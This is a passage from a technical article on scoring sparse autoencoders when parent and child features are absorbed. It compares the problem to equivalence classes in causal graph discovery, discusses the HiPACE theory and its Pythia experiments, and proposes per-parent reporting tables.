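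If the child sometimes fires alone, the planted and absorbed dictionaries are no longer equivalent, but the correction still brings MCC back to 1.0. Suppose 1% of inputs are c alone. The absorbed dictionary wrongly returns p + c for them, and the corrected parent latent also fires on them, so its precision is 25/26, or 0.96. This fault is visible in the corrected activations but not in the corrected directions.

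The parent also needs its own latent, which must fire when the parent is present without a child. Without this requirement, if all the children had absorbed the parent and no latent represented it alone, the tester could subtract p from each child and invent a new parent latent to receive it. That would give the SAE credit for something it never learned. A dead latent that happens to point along p should not qualify either.

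Even a legitimate correction produces a score for a dictionary that the user doesn't have. The user's "starts with S" latent still doesn't activate on "short", so the corrected score should accompany the original rather than replace it.

### Equivalent graphs in causal discovery

Researchers who infer cause-and-effect graphs from data face a similar scoring problem. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X and Z are independent once Y is known. The same is true if Z causes Y and Y causes X, or if Y causes both X and Z. Without further assumptions, observations can't distinguish these three graphs, which form a Markov equivalence class. Wahl and Runge (2024) explain in *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* that several standard algorithms return only such a class, even when they make no mistakes. Other methods can narrow down the class by making assumptions about the noise or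 the form of the effects.

A common way to score these algorithms is to convert both the true graph and the inferred one into diagrams of their classes. Each diagram keeps an arrow only if it points the same way in every graph in the class. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) does this before computing the structural Hamming distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and reversals needed to turn one graph into the other. *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) applies the conversion to algorithms that return a single graph, so that their score doesn't depend on which graph in the class they happen to return. Undoing absorption before computing MCC has the same purpose.

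*Sample, estimate, aggregate* (2024) instead scores against the single true graph and notes that even an oracle's expected score then depends on the size of the class. In the example with X, Y and Z, an oracle that picked one of the three graphs at random would get half the arrows right on average. Like the absorbed oracle's MCC of 0.854, that 50% results from a choice that can't be made from the data.

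#### What equal scores hide

Graphs in the same class can imply different effects for the same intervention. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, changing X changes Z, but if both arrows are reversed, it doesn't. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, therefore count the ordered pairs of variables for which a graph can lead to a wrong prediction about an intervention. In one example with five variables, they compare two graphs that are each one edit away from the true graph. The one with an unnecessary arrow causes no wrong predictions, while the one with a reversed arrow causes errors for 8 of the 20 pairs.

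When an algorithm returns a class of graphs, Peters and Bühlmann suggest computing the distance for each graph and reporting a lower and an upper bound. An SAE tester could do the same with MCC, which in the running example ranges from 0.854 for full absorption to 1.0 for none.

Wahl and Runge show how a single score for a whole equivalence class can mislead. They compare two causal chains that contain the same variables in different orders and share no edge. Neither chain's equivalence class determines any causal effect, so a version of the intervention distance designed for classes gives a perfect score of zero. Yet every graph in the inferred class has errors when compared with the true graph. Their own distances can't distinguish graphs within a class either, and they recommend using several measures together.

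No single distance avoids these problems. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) criticises the structural Hamming distance for ignoring the statistical models that the graphs represent, and the intervention distance because it can be zero for two different graphs. SAE evaluations should therefore report an intervention result alongside a corrected MCC, since the planted and absorbed dictionaries behave differently when a tester switches latents off.

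### Score the family instead of each latent

The tester can also score a family by whether its decoder columns together span the planted directions, ignoring how individual columns match them. One such score measures the share of each planted direction's squared length that lies within that span, then averages the shares. The planted and absorbed dictionaries both score 1.0, because p and p + c span the same plane as p and c. An SAE that lost the child and kept only p would score 0.5.

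This score detects lost information but not absorption. It would also be 1.0 for (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2, or for the planted dictionary with its decoder columns swapped. The score also needs a chance level for large families. A SynthSAEBench tree has 85 features in 768 dimensions, so 85 unrelated latents would capture about 11% of each direction.

#### The boundary in HiPACE

Zhang and colleagues developed a different family-level evaluation in *HiPACE*, based on a theory of when one shared direction is more efficient than several specific ones. Their generator uses a parent direction v and a residual direction rᵢ for each of K children, all orthogonal unit vectors. Child i has the direction v + αrᵢ, where α sets how much it differs from its siblings. Each child fires independently, and an input is the sum of the active children's directions, so an input with k active children equals kv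 plus α times the sum of their residuals.

The training objective is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. Zhang and colleagues compare two dictionaries for an input with k active children.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column per child, v + αrᵢ | k | 0 | λk |
| Only the parent's column, v | 1 | α²k | λ + α²k |

The losses are equal at λ = α²k/(k − 1), and above that value the parent's column alone gives the lower loss. With α² = 0.25, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. There is no boundary for one active child, because replacing one latent with another doesn't reduce the number of active latents.

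Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that the parent replaces the children, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. With α = 1, their child columns have the form p + c, like the child's column in the absorbed dictionary. A dictionary that *HiPACE* counts as unabsorbed therefore has fully absorbed columns in Chanin and colleagues' sense.

They tested the boundary on 30 combinations of family size and α², with 20,000 samples for each. They computed the costs of both dictionaries for every sample and found the penalty at which the parent's column won on at least half of the samples with two or more active children. The boundary predicted this penalty with an error of at most 5.3% in all 30 cases. This is a good check of the algebra and of using the most common number of active children in the formula, but it involved no SAE training.

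Trained TopK SAEs agreed less well with the prediction. On a smaller grid, the change came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 cases. The other four all had families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent column along with columns for the residuals. This may be because TopK SAEs have a fixed budget instead of a penalty. With five active children, α² = 0.25 and a budget of two latents, the parent plus one residual leaves a squared error of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for the parent alone and at least 1.75 for two child columns.

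#### Three meanings of absorption

An appendix to *HiPACE* distinguishes three notions of absorption. The structural notion is about whether the dictionary contains a column along the parent. Per-sample firing is about whether a child's latent fires when its child is active. Subset skipping is about whether a latent misses some members of its concept, which is closest to ordinary absorption. Applied to the running example, they give:

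| Test | Planted dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Has a column along the parent | Yes | Yes |
| Child's latent fires when the child is present | Yes | Yes |
| Parent's latent skips the child's inputs | No | Yes |

Only subset skipping separates the two dictionaries, and Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't predict it. They also use the distinction between subset skipping and the structural notion of absorption to explain an apparent conflict over Matryoshka SAEs. Reports that these SAEs reduce absorption concern subset skipping. In the *HiPACE* theory, the parent replaces children at a lower penalty in Matryoshka SAEs, but this concerns the structural notion.

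#### Results on a language model

Zhang and colleagues ran a test on real activations, using TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and word families from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. They calculated a gap for each family by measuring how well the parent's direction matched the SAE's decoder columns and subtracting the average match for the children. The gap should be smaller when the predicted boundary is higher, because the children are then more likely to keep their own columns.

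They chose the exact measure using one set of families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. Controlling for family size, the correlation with the predicted boundary was −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families). None of 500 random regroupings of the children gave a correlation as strong, so the result depends on the real family groupings.

However, the measure used the family's average direction at layer 6 but its first principal component at layer 11, where the average was indistinguishable from random groupings. The predicted boundary and the gap also both depend on how tightly a family's activations cluster, so they could be correlated even if sparse coding weren't the cause. An SAE with random weights would be a useful control.

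Zhang and colleagues' original preregistered prediction failed. They measured how many words in a family shared the same strongest latent, and defined success as a correlation of −0.6 or below. The result was +0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.13 to +0.62, and a repeat on the larger Pythia-410M gave +0.49. They traced the positive sign largely to family size. A family of K words can't score below 1/K on this measure, because its most common latent must be the strongest for at least one word. After they subtracted 1/K, the correlations were close to zero, so the correction removed the contrary result without supporting the theory. They developed the family measure afterwards. The test on new families is good evidence for that later measure, but not for the original prediction.

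Zhang and colleagues' interventions couldn't distinguish parent from child. At layer 6, adding the parent's direction raised the model's preference for the parent category by a median of 0.0523 logits. Adding a child's direction had the same effect to four decimal places. Reversing the parent's direction lowered the preference by 0.0474, and random directions changed it by less than 0.001. The family's directions therefore affect the output, but the result doesn't show which latent represents the parent. They attribute the effect to the family's subspace and propose testing parent and child directions that are at right angles to each other.

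### Signs of absorption in the weights and activations

Outside planted data, the tester doesn't know the true directions and can't apply these corrections exactly. Chanin and colleagues suggest checking the SAE's weights for latents whose encoder row and decoder column point in different directions, although they warn that absorption isn't the only possible cause.

In the absorbed dictionary, the cosine between encoder and decoder is 0.707 for both latents, compared with 1.0 in the planted dictionary. With four absorbed children, the parent's encoder row is p − c₁ − c₂ − c₃ − c₄, and its cosine with p drops to 0.447. Comparing two latents can be more informative than examining one, because the child's decoder column overlaps with the parent's decoder column while the child's encoder row does not. Cao and colleagues derive the same pattern for a trained parent and child. The child's encoder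 row is approximately its decoder column minus the parent's share, so it is nearly orthogonal to the parent's decoder column.

Overlapping features produce the same pattern without any hierarchy. If two independent features have directions p and (p + c)/√2, a correct SAE needs the same encoder rows as the absorbed dictionary, along p − c and c, to keep them apart. Co-firing can distinguish the cases, because independent features sometimes fire together, while the two absorbed latents never do.

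Matching encoders and decoders don't rule out absorption either. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can use p and (p + c)/√2 as both encoder rows and decoder columns. On p + c, it keeps only the second latent, as a matching pursuit SAE would, so the absorption is complete.

Zhang and colleagues measured this cosine for the latents that were most often the strongest in 50 WordNet families and found a median of 0.94. They took this as evidence against feature hedging, but *Feature Hedging* found that hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so hedged latents would also have a high cosine. The result is better evidence against strong absorption than against hedging, but it is still weak because these were TopK SAEs.

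#### Several peaks in the activations

A follow-up post to the original absorption paper, on tied SAEs, suggests another clue. A latent that follows one feature of roughly constant strength has a single peak in its activation histogram. In the tied SAE with five latents for 20 features, the two latents that had mixed a child with its parent each had four peaks. Each fired strongly when its own child was present and weakly when only the parent was, and its negative component of the other child split both levels in two.

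In an ordinary SAE, this method detects partial absorption but misses full absorption.

| Latent | Activation on p | Activation on p + c | Peaks above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's, planted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Parent's, half absorbed | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Parent's, fully absorbed | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Hedged, along p + 0.236c | 0.97 | 1.20 | 2 |

Extra peaks can also come from a feature that has several typical strengths, from overlapping features, or from the mix of texts in the data. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which can make one latent fire at several levels without any parent or child feature.

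The researchers tried to use the peaks to improve training by penalising each latent for overlapping with inputs on which it fired weakly. In the first toy model, this recovered the planted features. When the parent was a feature that the SAE should have had room for, the remaining latents were clean but no latent represented the parent. The researchers couldn't get the method to work well on language models, and suspect that the peaks overlap too much in those models.

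### What to report for each parent

A useful report gives the recall of the parent's latent, the amount of the parent in each child's column, which equivalence case the data falls under, and an intervention result. The table shows these for the four-child example, in which the parent fires on 25% of inputs, four mutually exclusive children fire on 5% each, and all strengths are 1. The values are calculated for hand-built dictionaries.

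| | Planted | Half absorbed | Fully absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the parent's latent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Parent in each child's column, per unit of child | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Equivalence case | Exact for any amount up to 1 | Exact for any amount up to 1 | Exact for any amount up to 1 |
| Parent's latent off: average fall in the parent readout | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Parent's latent off: fall in the joint readout on p + c₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
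| MCC, before and after undoing absorption | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.916, 1.0 | 0.766, 1.0 |

The parent readout averages over all inputs with the parent, and the joint readout uses the first child, c₁. In a faithful dictionary, switching off the parent's latent should lower the parent readout by 1.0 but leave the joint readout unchanged, so the report has to name the readout as well as give the number.

Recall alone would miss the half-absorbed dictionary, but measuring how much of the parent feature is in the children's columns would detect it. If MCC is still below 1.0 after the correction, the remaining gap is due to something other than absorption.

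A table for each parent is impractical in a benchmark with hundreds of them, but the report can give the spread of these values at each level of the tree. Equivalence should be judged separately for each child. If the tester changed the generator so that the first child sometimes fired alone, only c₁ would be a correct column for that child, and any parent direction in it would count as an error. The columns of the other three children could still contain up to one unit of the parent without being wrong.
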